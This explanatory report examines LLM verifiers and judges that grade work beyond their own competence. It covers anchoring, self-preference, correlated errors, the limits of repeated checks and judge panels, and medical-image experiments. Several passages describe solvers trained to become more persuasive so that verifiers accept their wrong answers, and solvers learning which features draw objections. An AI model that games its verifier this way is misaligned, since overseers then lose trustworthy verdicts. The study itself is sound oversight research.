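# Shared blind spots when an AI model grades work beyond its own ability

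## What it means to grade work one could not do

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, write more code, mathematics and prose than people can check, so developers have models check it. One model, the solver, produces an answer or a piece of work, and another, the verifier, decides whether it is correct. Research papers also call the solver a generator or a policy, and the verifier a judge or a grader. The verifier typically receives the problem and the solver's answer, writes out some reasoning and ends with a verdict. This report concerns verifiers that have no answer key. If such a verifier could not have solved the problem itself, it is unclear what its verdict is based on.

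### Two roles, often one model

When a system is in use, it can draw answers from the solver until the verifier accepts one, a procedure called rejection sampling. A verifier can also be used for evaluation. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes product teams that cannot read every output, so they have an LLM judge score the outputs and keep the prompts, agents and models that score well. In training, the verdict serves as a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the solver to produce more of what the verifier accepted.

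The same model can both solve a problem and grade the solution. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, can be used to solve the problem in one session and to grade the solution in the next. This often happens, partly because a developer has only one best model and wants it for both jobs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Variation in Verification* that practitioners tend to pick a strong model as verifier because they assume that a better solver makes a better checker.

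Some training methods use the same model as solver and grader. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes training a model to solve tasks and to judge its own solutions, with rewards for both based on reference solutions. Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies a riskier loop without reference solutions, in which a model generates answers, judges them, and learns to prefer the ones it accepted.

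*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three pairings of solver and verifier. In self-verification, the same model solves and verifies. In same-family verification, the two are related models, such as a large and a small version from one series. In cross-family verification, they come from different developers or have different base models.

### The competence frontier

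A model answers with some randomness, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The natural measure of its ability is therefore its pass rate, the share of its independent attempts that are correct. Zhou, Xu and colleagues estimate it from 64 attempts per problem. The pass rate is near one on easy problems, and the range of difficulty over which it falls from high to near zero is the model's competence frontier. By this measure, a model grades work beyond its ability when its own pass rate on the problem is close to zero. An estimate from 64 attempts can miss rare successes, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get no correct answers in about half of such tests.

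A model's frontier depends on the kind of task. Gozel asked two judge models to write a short program that merges overlapping intervals. The larger, more expensive model succeeded in one of three attempts, while the smaller one succeeded in all three. Three attempts each is a small sample, but it is enough to show the risk of inferring a model's frontier from its size or price.

When the same weights act as both solver and verifier, the two frontiers coincide, so the verifier is least able to solve the problems on which the solver most needs checking. How bad this is depends on whether the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer, which the pass rate doesn't measure. If a model fails a problem every time but its wrong answers scatter, a second attempt will disagree with the first and reveal a problem, but if it makes the same mistake each time, the second attempt will confirm the first.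 Two models that both accept the same false claim are in false agreement. One way to measure how far two models' failures coincide is their error correlation, which is the correlation between their errors over the same items.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The case for letting a model grade work it could not do starts from the observation that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Solving a Sudoku takes many trials and dead ends, but checking a completed grid only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. In complexity theory, the study of how much work computational problems require, the class NP contains problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution. Similarly, checking a proposed solution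 to an equation by substitution can often be much shorter than deriving it.

AI safety researchers built a strategy on this observation. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, listed "Evaluation is easier than generation" among his reasons for optimism in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), and called it a very general principle that also holds for alignment research. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* applies the principle to code. People are poor at finding bugs in a large code base, but if a second model points to a suspected bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real.

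John Wentworth disagrees that checking work is generally easy, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* he traces much of his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to this question. He argues that if checking is generally easy, delegating work to AI is viable in some deep and general sense, and that otherwise there is much less reason for optimism.

Sceptics of the claim that checking work is easier than doing it point out that writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it offers no evidence about problems in general. Defenders answer that whoever delegates the work can reject any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a plainer one. That seems right for an honest contractor, but the argument is weaker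 where training or selection rewards work for looking clear, because some of the work that survives will look clear and be wrong. Everyday experience can't settle the question either, because it doesn't include errors that nobody can recognise. The solution is to test the claim where the truth is available, by running the code or consulting a sealed answer key, as most experiments on AI verifiers do.

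By 2025 the idea had become a rule of thumb for training. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei notes that checking is not always easier than doing the task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. He adds that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and with good test cases nobody needs to read the code. Such aids are outside anchors, which are sources of truth that do not come from the models under examination, such as an executed test, a measurement or a formal proof checker. Verifying with an outside anchor is a different task from reading an answer and forming an opinion.

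Without an outside reference, the advantage of checking over solving depends on the task and on the method of checking. Lu and colleagues contrast Sudoku with matrix multiplication, where they see no comparable shortcut because the obvious way to check a product is to multiply again. A shortcut does exist, but the verifier has to use it. Multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results will usually expose a wrong product within a few trials. Images pose a similar problem. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proposed answer to a question about a medical scan supplies a hypothesis without the evidence to test it, so the verifier may have to find the same lesion or count the same objects again.

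People can recognise names they cannot recall, and Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found something similar in models. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, although with too little exposure they could do neither. This qualifies the view of Lu and colleagues that verifying an answer on knowledge tasks needs essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Recognition helps a verifier but is unreliable, because when the researchers retrained the models on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer but went on confirming the old one as well.

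A long argument with one missing case is even harder to grade. A proof might divide the possibilities into four cases, treat each correctly, and overlook a fifth. Every line is true, so reading line by line will not find the error. The verifier must work out the full list of cases, which may well have been the hard part of the problem. Leike's point about bugs applies here, since the flaw becomes obvious once someone names the fifth case, but that helps only if someone is able to name it.

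In open-ended work such as fiction, there may be no correct answer to check against. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) still assumes that judging is easier than creating, because creating requires searching a vast space and judging does not. It concedes that the verifier judges the quality of such work only approximately, so using it to select outputs raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any particular output is good.

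### What a verdict is worth

Four quantities describe a verifier's performance, and relying on one alone can mislead. The false acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain, which is precision minus the solver's accuracy without a verifier.

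Let a model attempt 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, once each, and then grade its own answers.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers produced | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong answers produced | 20 | 80 |
| Correct answers accepted | 76 | 15 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 | 56 |
| False acceptance rate | 70% | 70% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 25% |
| Precision | 84% | 21% |
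| Verifier gain | 4 points | 1 point |

The false acceptance rate is the same in both columns. A user who relies on accepted answers is right 84% of the time on the easy problems but only 21% of the time on the hard ones, about one percentage point better than the solver alone. The user would see little of this drop in the number of accepted answers, which falls from 90 to 71 while the number of correct answers falls from 80 to 20.

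Most of the fall in precision comes from the solver. With 80 wrong answers instead of 20, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers lets through 56 errors instead of 14. The fall in gain comes from the verifier. How informative an acceptance is depends on the ratio between the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Multiplying the solver's odds of being right by this ratio gives the odds that an accepted answer is right. On the easy problems the ratio is 95 to 70, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into about 5.4 to 1. On the hard problems it is 75 to 70, which barely changes the odds. If the verifier had still accepted 95% of correct answers on the hard set, precision would have been only 25%, but the gain would have been five points, slightly more than on the easy set. If the two acceptance rates were equal, the verdict would carry no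 information, even if the verifier wrote a page of careful-looking reasoning each time.

Lu and colleagues intend gain to mean the improvement from unlimited rejection sampling, and in their tests it predicted the real improvement better with ten attempts than with three. The invented example has one attempt per problem, so the gain comes from discarding rejected answers, and no additional problems are solved. If a solver gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, resampling cannot help, however good the verifier is.

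A verifier with a 70% false acceptance rate may simply be lenient, accepting 70% of any model's mistakes. The rate alone is not evidence of a shared blind spot, which is a set of items on which the solver errs and the verifier accepts the error more often than would happen if their mistakes were independent. Distinguishing the two requires comparing how the verifier treats different models' errors.

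### Why a check fails

The simplest cause is that the verifier cannot do the task itself. Gozel gave judges a second small programming task, parsing written durations, which neither judge solved in three attempts. The larger judge's program accepted malformed input it should have rejected, so comparing candidates with it did not reveal the same fault in them. Telling the judge to be careful would not have supplied the idea it was missing.

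In other cases the verifier has the ability but does not use it. One version of this is what psychologists call anchoring, and the verifier's anchor is the answer it is grading. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) cites the classic demonstration by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which subjects estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations at 25% after a wheel of fortune had shown 10, and at 45% after it had shown 65.

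Chenyu Zhou's experiment separates anchoring from inability. The judge was a small model that solved grade-school mathematics problems with 93% accuracy. Zhou showed it wrong answers from a solver that training had made more persuasive, and told it to recompute each result. It accepted 72% of them. When Zhou had it write down its own answer before making any comparison, with the solver's answer still in view, acceptance fell to 1.2%. In this procedure, called commit-first judging, the judge fixes its own answer before using the solver's, and accepts only a match. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so one that errs on 7% of problems should accept far fewer than 72% of wrong answers. Zhou attributes the excess to anchoring.

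Real failures often combine inability with anchoring. On the interval task, Gozel's larger judge gave full marks to a program that merged intervals which do not touch, and quoted the faulty line as a reason for the score. Gozel attributes this to inability, since most of the judge's own attempts contained variants of the same misconception. But when the judge had to commit to a solution before grading, it happened to write a correct one and no longer passed the faulty program, so some of the original failure must have been anchoring. In medical images, Jin and colleagues found that inability played the larger part. When they hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the problem afresh, it made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases, which suggests that hiding the answer does little for a model that misreads the scan in the same way on its own.

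Verifiers may also favour their own style of text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) links the effect to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. Judges scored predictable text higher whether or not they had written it, and a model's own output tends to be predictable to it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even with authorship hidden.

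A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may look as if it favours itself when it simply cannot tell which answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge still chooses the wrong answer, self-preference cannot be the reason. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of about 90% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. The remaining self-preference is real but much smaller than the earlier literature suggested.

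Inability is the only one of these causes that is a limit of competence. Changing the order of work can remove anchoring, and using a judge with a different writing style can remove a bias toward one model's style, but neither change makes the verifier better at the task. A verifier that cannot find the solution still needs an outside reference, or a part of the problem that is easier to check than to solve.

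## What theory says about checks with correlated errors

A second check helps only when it catches an error that the first check missed. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims will together miss 4% of them if their errors are independent, and 20% if they accept the same false claims. Their individual error rates don't determine how much their errors overlap.

### Two models judging the same claims

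In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) analyse the simplest case, in which two models separately judge the same fixed list of claims. For each false claim on the list, E₁ is 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if the first model rejects it. E₂ is defined the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ over the false claims are the models' false acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA.

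The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p₁p₂. Their correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

This is an identity, so it holds however the models work. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the remainder is the overlap due to correlation.

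The error rates also set upper and lower limits on FA, called the Fréchet limits. Two models cannot jointly accept more false claims than the stricter one accepts alone, so FA is at most min(p₁, p₂). If p₁ + p₂ is more than 1, the two sets of accepted false claims must overlap, so FA is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Otherwise the lower limit is zero.

Someone who reviews only the cases where the models disagree will want to know what share of the more accurate model's errors the other model exposes. Gorbett and colleagues call this the coverage:

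C = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂)

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Then p₁p₂ is 4% and the product of the two standard deviations is 16%, so FA is 4% + ρ × 16%.

| Error correlation ρ | False agreement FA | Coverage C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A developer can reduce false agreement by choosing a more accurate second model or one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's, and the formula lets the developer compare the two options. At a correlation of 0.5, a second model that accepts 20% of false claims leaves 12% false agreement. A second model with independent errors would leave the same 12% even if it accepted 60% of false claims. Independence can therefore make up for a much higher error rate, but only up to a point. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a more diverse overseer may have a higher error rate that offsets its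 lower correlation.

Correlations are easy to misread when the error rates differ. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, independent errors would overlap on 0.5% of the claims, and the overlap can be at most 5%. At that maximum, the weaker model repeats every mistake the better model makes, but the correlation is only about 0.69, which looks moderate.

In ordinary grading, the solver writes the answers instead of drawing them from a fixed list of claims, so the verifier sees only the errors that this solver makes. The relevant false acceptance rate is the verifier's rate on those errors, which may be much higher than its rate on false claims from other sources. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output.

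### Committing to an answer first

A verifier that commits first and accepts only a match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Zhou turns this into a limit on its false acceptance rate:

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − the verifier's solving accuracy on the problems where the solver's answer is wrong

The bound uses the verifier's accuracy when it solves problems without help. If the solver's answer influences the verifier's own, accuracy measured in a separate test no longer applies. Acceptances above the limit are therefore a sign of anchoring, and Zhou uses the excess to measure it. If the judge that accepted 72% of wrong answers followed its instructions to solve first and then compare, at least 1.2 bits of information passed from the solver's answer into the judge's.

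The bound uses the verifier's accuracy on the problems that the solver got wrong, which may be far lower than its overall accuracy. Zhou's setting was favourable because many of the problems the solver got wrong were easy for a judge able to work them out. The solver had to answer without reasoning at length and got about 70% of the audited problems wrong. The judge erred on 7% of problems, and even if the solver had also got all of these wrong, the upper bound would have been only about 10%.

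When the verifier is the solver itself, working under the same conditions, the ceiling can be much higher. Its own solution is then just a second attempt, and the false-agreement formula, applied to errors in solving, gives the chance that both attempts fail. If the model fails on a share ε of problems and the correlation between failures on two attempts is ρ, both attempts fail on ε² + ρε(1−ε) of the problems. Dividing by ε, the share on which the first attempt failed, gives the model's error rate on the problems it has just got wrong:

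ε + ρ(1−ε)

For a model that fails on 10% of problems, the upper bound on the false acceptance rate is 10% if its failures are random, 55% if their correlation is 0.5, and 100%, which rules nothing out, if it always fails on the same problems. An auditor who used the overall error rate of 10% as the upper bound might blame anchoring for acceptances that come from inability.

The false acceptance rate may be below the ceiling because a verifier can make a different error from the solver. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had models answer each problem eight times and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning on, the chance ranged from 0.19 on competition mathematics to 0.77 on multiple-choice questions. With reasoning off and the weights unchanged, it was lower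 in all ten comparisons. Reasoning made the models wrong less often but made their remaining errors more alike. These averages include every problem with at least two wrong answers, so they only approximate the figure for problems that the model never solves.

Using a larger model may not reduce such errors either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families on science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one attempt to the next, but the number of errors they consistently repeated stayed about the same or rose slightly.

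Pass rate and coincidence together determine whether a match counts in an answer's favour. Let q be a model's pass rate on one problem, and let c be the chance that two of its wrong answers coincide. If the solver's answer is right, a second attempt by the same model matches it with probability q. If the solver's answer is wrong, a second attempt matches it with probability (1−q)c. A match supports the answer only if q is greater than (1−q)c, which requires

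q > c / (1+c)

If c is 0.5, a match is evidence that the answer is right only when the pass rate exceeds one third. At a pass rate of 10%, the judge would match a correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong one 45% of the time, so a match is evidence that the answer is wrong. In one of Zhou's programming tests, committing first improved a larger judge but slightly worsened the smallest one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

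Zhou's bound also requires answers that can be compared exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct programs or proofs rarely match word for word, so somebody has to decide whether the verifier's solution is equivalent to the solver's. A model that makes this decision while seeing the solver's work can be anchored again. Even where exact comparison works, it checks only the final answer, so a faulty derivation that ends at the right number will pass.

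### Repeating the check

A developer can also run the same verifier several times and keep only the answers that pass every time. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) calculates the benefit when the checks err independently. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the same factor, which is 4 for a verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 55% of the time, more than 99.9% of the answers that pass five such checks are correct.

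*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) makes the strong assumption that a judge's verdicts are independent if each query is sent in a fresh context. A fresh context does prevent one verdict from influencing the next, but the same weights still process the same answer. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) explains that repeated calls are independent for a given item but dependent across a set of items, because they share the item. A verifier that accepts an answer once is therefore likely to accept it again.

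*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) extends Aksu's calculation to allow for this. Each wrong answer has its own hidden acceptance rate α, the probability that a single verifier call accepts it. It passes k calls with probability αᵏ, so the share of the solver's wrong answers that pass all k is the average of αᵏ across them.

If α is 0.1 for every wrong answer, three checks let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1% of errors. If the verifier instead always accepts 5% of the errors and α is about 0.053 for the rest, the average α is still 0.1, but three checks let through about 5% of errors. The table shows how many of 1,000 wrong answers remain after repeated checks. Its last column adds a case in which α varies smoothly, with most values near zero and a few near one.

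| Checks passed | α = 0.1 for all errors | α = 1 for 5% of errors | α varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 | 53 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 36 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 11 |

In all three cases, a developer who ran one check would measure the same false acceptance rate of 10%. With two checks, the developer would see that the verdicts are correlated but couldn't tell a fixed blind spot from a smooth spread of difficulty, because both have the same average α and the same correlation between verdicts, about 0.47. These two cases diverge only from the third check onward.

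Later checks are weaker because earlier ones remove the errors that the verifier can catch and leave those it can't. When 5% of errors have α = 1, they make up half of the 100 wrong answers left after one check and 50 of the 53 left after two. Han shows that if the verifier never rejects correct answers and α varies between errors, each extra check adds less evidence than the one before. Aksu's formula is then exact for the first check and too optimistic for every later one.

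In one of Han's examples, the solver is right half the time, the average α is 0.3, and the correlation between verdicts is 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, 99.8% of the answers that pass five checks would be correct. With the correlation, only 95.3% are correct, which makes errors among the accepted answers about twenty times as common as they would be under independence.

If the verifier always accepts a share b of the solver's errors, then no number of checks can raise the precision above

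p / (p + (1−p)b)

where p is the solver's accuracy. With b at 5%, the limit is 98.8% for a solver that is right 80% of the time and 83% for one that is right 20% of the time. If harder problems also raise b to 50%, the limit for the weaker solver falls to 33%. The blind spot therefore does the most damage where the solver is already weak.

These limits assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Real verifiers also reject some correct work, and repeating the check increases these losses. Han gives an example in which a single check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, with both rates varying between answers. If the solver is right half the time, precision peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty. Few correct answers are convincing enough to pass every time, but a larger share of wrong answers are, so long sequences of checks eventually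 favour errors. If the solver can keep producing new candidates, false rejections cause delays, but a correct candidate is still less likely to survive a long sequence than a short one.

Repeated verdicts from real models are so correlated that repetition adds little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten verdicts per item from seven open models, with and without a reference answer in the prompt. On the balanced half of their data, the correlation ρ between verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten verdicts contain as much information as 10/(1+9ρ) independent ones, or between 1.07 and 1.81. By the same formula, even unlimited repetition would be worth no more than two independent verdicts.

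Aksu also proves that no series of verifiers working from the same evidence can outperform the best decision that evidence allows. This may be a weak restriction for a mathematical proof, since the text can contain everything needed to judge it. In that case the verifier is limited by its ability to use the text, and asking it again does little to improve that ability.

Han's model assumes that verdicts on the same answer are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and they differ only by chance. This fits repeated calls with the same model and prompt, but not a loop in which the solver revises the answer after reading the verifier's objections, because the answer changes between checks. A solver that learns which features draw objections could raise α without correcting the error. A single α also doesn't describe verifiers from different families, because each verifier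 has its own acceptance rate for each wrong answer. An extra check then helps to the extent that it rejects wrong answers the earlier verifiers accepted.

### Votes among several judges

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that with three or more models, correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together. Applying the false-agreement formula to each pair in a panel of different judges therefore can't show how often the whole panel accepts a false claim. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of false claims and the error correlation in every pair is 0.5, so that each pair jointly accepts 12%. All three judges might then accept anything from 4% to 12% of the false claims. The rate is 12% if the third judge accepts every false claim that any two accept, and 4% if no false claim is accepted by exactly one judge, in which case the third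 judge rejects most of those that two accept.

Some claims may be hard for every model, and Chen shows how much this matters in large panels. Suppose every judge wrongly accepts the same one in nine false claims, and each judge errs independently 10% of the time on the rest. Each judge still accepts 20% of false claims, and each pair still has a correlation of 0.5. Even a panel of a hundred judges that accepts a claim only when all of them agree would accept 11% of the false claims. A forecast based only on pairwise correlations could put that figure far lower.

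Majority voting has a similar floor. If judges' errors are independent once the item is fixed, the share of wrong votes in a large panel approaches the judges' error rate on that item, so the majority gets the item wrong if that rate is above one half. Aksu concludes that correlation does lasting harm only if the error rate exceeds one half on some items. Otherwise, it only slows the panel's approach to the right answer as judges are added.

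Pairwise correlation does limit how high this floor can be. In an example from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), each attempt at a ledger transaction fails 5.5% of the time and the correlation between attempts is 0.12. If the correlation comes from rare shocks that make every attempt fail, the majority's error rate cannot fall below 0.7%, however many attempts there are. Other patterns of shared failure could raise the floor to at most 3.1%.

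Zhou's result on panels covers a much wider class of voting rules. It assumes that wrong answers differ in how plausible they look, that every judge is at least as likely to accept a more plausible wrong answer as a less plausible one, and that the judges decide independently for a given level of plausibility. The panel may use any rule that accepts when all the judges accept and is monotone, meaning that an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Unanimity, majority voting and weighted votes with positive weights all qualify.

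This holds because the panel accepts whenever every judge accepts, whatever the rule. At a given level of plausibility, the panel's probability of accepting is therefore at least the product of the judges' individual probabilities. If each judge's probability approaches 1, the product does too, and so does the panel's probability.

If three judges each accept a highly plausible wrong answer with probability 0.95, the panel accepts it 86% of the time when the vote must be unanimous and 99% of the time when a majority is enough. For an implausible wrong answer that each judge accepts with probability 0.1, these figures are 0.1% and 2.8%. The panel is very good at removing errors that a single judge usually catches anyway, but it does little about plausible ones.

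Average acceptance rates don't show whether judges make the same mistakes. Suppose half the wrong answers are plausible and half are not, and each judge accepts 52.5% of them overall. Multiplying the averages for three judges, as if they were independent, predicts that they will unanimously accept 14% of the wrong answers, but the true figure is 43%. The prediction is too low because all the judges are more likely to accept the plausible answers. Adding more judges of the same kind makes the prediction worse.

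A rule that isn't monotone could reject answers that every judge approves, but it would also reject many correct answers, since those tend to win unanimous approval too. In the model in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), a single hidden factor makes the agents' votes positively correlated, both on proposals that deserve approval and on those that don't. Every rule based only on the votes, monotone or not, then leaves some risk of error, however large the committee grows.

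It is a simplification to assume that all judges share one plausibility signal. One judge may give higher scores to confident prose and another to tidy code, and a wrong answer has to satisfy both to pass a unanimous vote. If the solver isn't adapting to the panel, perhaps few of its errors will. Training the solver against the panel can produce more errors that all the judges accept, as it did in Zhou's experiments.

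Zhou's argument also stops applying if one judge's verdict doesn't depend on plausibility, for example because that judge runs the program. A failed test then blocks the answer under unanimity, but under majority voting the other two judges in the example would outvote that judge 90% of the time.

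## Experiments that compare a model's own errors with those of others

Researchers need a crossed design to find out whether a verifier is especially lenient with its own mistakes. In this design, several models produce wrong answers, and each model judges all the wrong answers, including its own. The most careful experiment of this kind uses questions about medical images.

### Six models judge one another's mistakes

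Jin and colleagues built an auditing procedure called VeriMap and ran it on six small open vision-language models, which take both images and text as input and have roughly four to eight billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets and asked, for example, what kind of scan an image is, which organ it shows or where a finding lies. The researchers showed each model its own unchanged answer in a fresh session, together with the image and the question, and asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. A separate text model labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, and a human expert agreed with 98 of 100 sampled labels.

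On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. They accepted correct answers only slightly more often, about 81% of the time, judging from the paper's averages. At these rates, if a model answers 41% of questions correctly, about 45% of the answers it accepts are correct.

For the crossed experiment, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had all six judge each one, without telling them which model had written it. This produced 122,364 verdicts. Because all the answers were wrong, every verdict that accepted one was a mistake.

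They then fitted a regression that predicts whether a verifier will accept a given wrong answer. One term measures how lenient the verifier is in general, and another how convincing verifiers in general find the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer. Further terms account for how hard the question is to judge, both for all verifiers and for this one in particular. The last term applies only when the verifier wrote the answer itself. It gives an odds ratio, the factor by which this multiplies the odds of acceptance.

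All six odds ratios were well above 1, ranging from 2.32 to 8.53, so in this setting a model is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it produced that answer itself. If a verifier accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers on some kind of question, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 78% of its own, and 8.53 means it accepts 93%.

This could be because models prefer their own answers, whether right or wrong. To test that, Jin and colleagues drew a smaller sample of 1,200 answers, half of them correct, and had all six models judge these too. The last two columns of the table show how much more often each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers in this second experiment, after adjustment.

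| Verifier | Own-error odds ratio | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13 points | 14 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36 points | 10 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18 points | 8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14 points | 13 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 6 points | 13 points |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 19 points | 5 points |

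The models favoured their own wrong answers by about 18 points on average and their own correct answers by about 10. Jin and colleagues conclude that the preference is stronger for errors, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the preference itself. Verifiers already accept most correct answers, so a preference has less room to raise the acceptance rate. When expressed as an odds ratio, the difference between wrong and correct answers was not statistically significant for any single verifier. Much of the effect therefore seems to be a general preference for their own answers, which is harmful when the answer is wrong.

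A model can show such a preference without recognising its own work. Its answer is the one it rated most plausible from the scan, and it will probably rate that answer highly again. The regression can't separate this from a preference for familiar wording, because it counts another model's wrong answer as foreign even when it is identical to the verifier's own. Jin and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but the answers are short and offer little style to recognise, so a repeated misreading of the image seems the likelier explanation.

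Medical images may also be an unusually bad case. When the researchers compared five models on samples of medical and general images, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on the medical ones. The size of the effect could be quite different in text, or in models many times larger.

Some less controlled evidence comes from programming. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 judge solutions to contest problems. It passed its own programs more readily than those of another model, QwQ-32B. The study didn't adjust for how convincing each model's errors were.

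Their results on tests are more informative. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs of its tests, its programs passed up to 40% more often than on the official tests. When the model wrote only the inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs, the excess was at most 5%, so most of the inflation came from errors in the expected outputs the model wrote. Running the code is an independent check only if the expected outputs come from another source.

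### Looking at the problem again

Hiding the original answer and solving the problem again, a possible remedy if a verifier tends to find its own answer plausible, helped very little in the medical study. Of the new answers, 79.0% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. Jin and colleagues found, using a stricter count, that only 8.3% of 1,503 re-solved questions were answered correctly.

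Verification got worse when the procedure accepted an answer if it agreed with a new, independent attempt. Average false acceptance rose from 71% to about 90%. This is within Zhou's limit on commit-first judging, which is about 92% for a model that corrects only about 8% of its errors.

Marking the relevant region on the image, or cropping to it, produced no clear improvement either. To test how much the models relied on the scan, the researchers replaced each one with the most similar image they could find in the same dataset and for the same type of question. In a sample of answers the models had accepted, they still accepted 74% of the wrong ones and 80% of the correct ones after the swap. Some of the substitute images may have shown the same finding, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored the scan, but using it barely helped them separate right answers from wrong ones.

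Phi-4-Multimodal often accepted contradictory answers. The researchers took 255 cases in which it had accepted one answer but had produced a different one itself, then asked it to judge its own answer in the same way. It accepted both answers in 73% of cases. In 68 of the cases, one answer was a plain yes and the other a plain no, and the model accepted both in 63 of these.

MirageCheck, the repair that Jin and colleagues propose, replaces the general question of whether an answer is right with a narrow question about the image. It applies only to answers that the verifier has already accepted, and it uses the same model throughout, in separate sessions:

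1. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer, which supplies a rival. A text-only session then compares the two and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as which side of the chest a shadow is on.
2. A fresh session sees the image and this neutral question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. Another text-only session receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if it picks the original.

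The rival answer only determines what to look for and is not counted as a vote. This matters because a rival from the same model is often wrong too. In a test on part of the data, counting the rival as a vote left accuracy unchanged at 63%.

Averaged over models and datasets, MirageCheck cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 71% to 45%, but it also cut the rate for correct answers from about 81% to 64%. On balance, the verdict became more informative. For the solver that is right 41% of the time, about half of the accepted answers would now be right, compared with 45% before. The strongest alternative, in which the model describes the image before it sees the answer, accepted wrong answers at a rate 14.6 points higher than MirageCheck, although the gap is 19.4 points in the paper's main table.

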